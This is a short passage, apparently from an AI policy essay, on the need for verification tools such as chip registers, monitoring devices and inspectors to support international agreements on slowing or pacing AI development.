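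More ambitious agreements need better verification tools. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked their government to support an international effort to build them. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification technology, even to those who doubt that a slowdown will be necessary. Harris expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into a sudden deal. If so, they would have to rely on whatever chip registers, monitoring devices and trained inspectors already existed.
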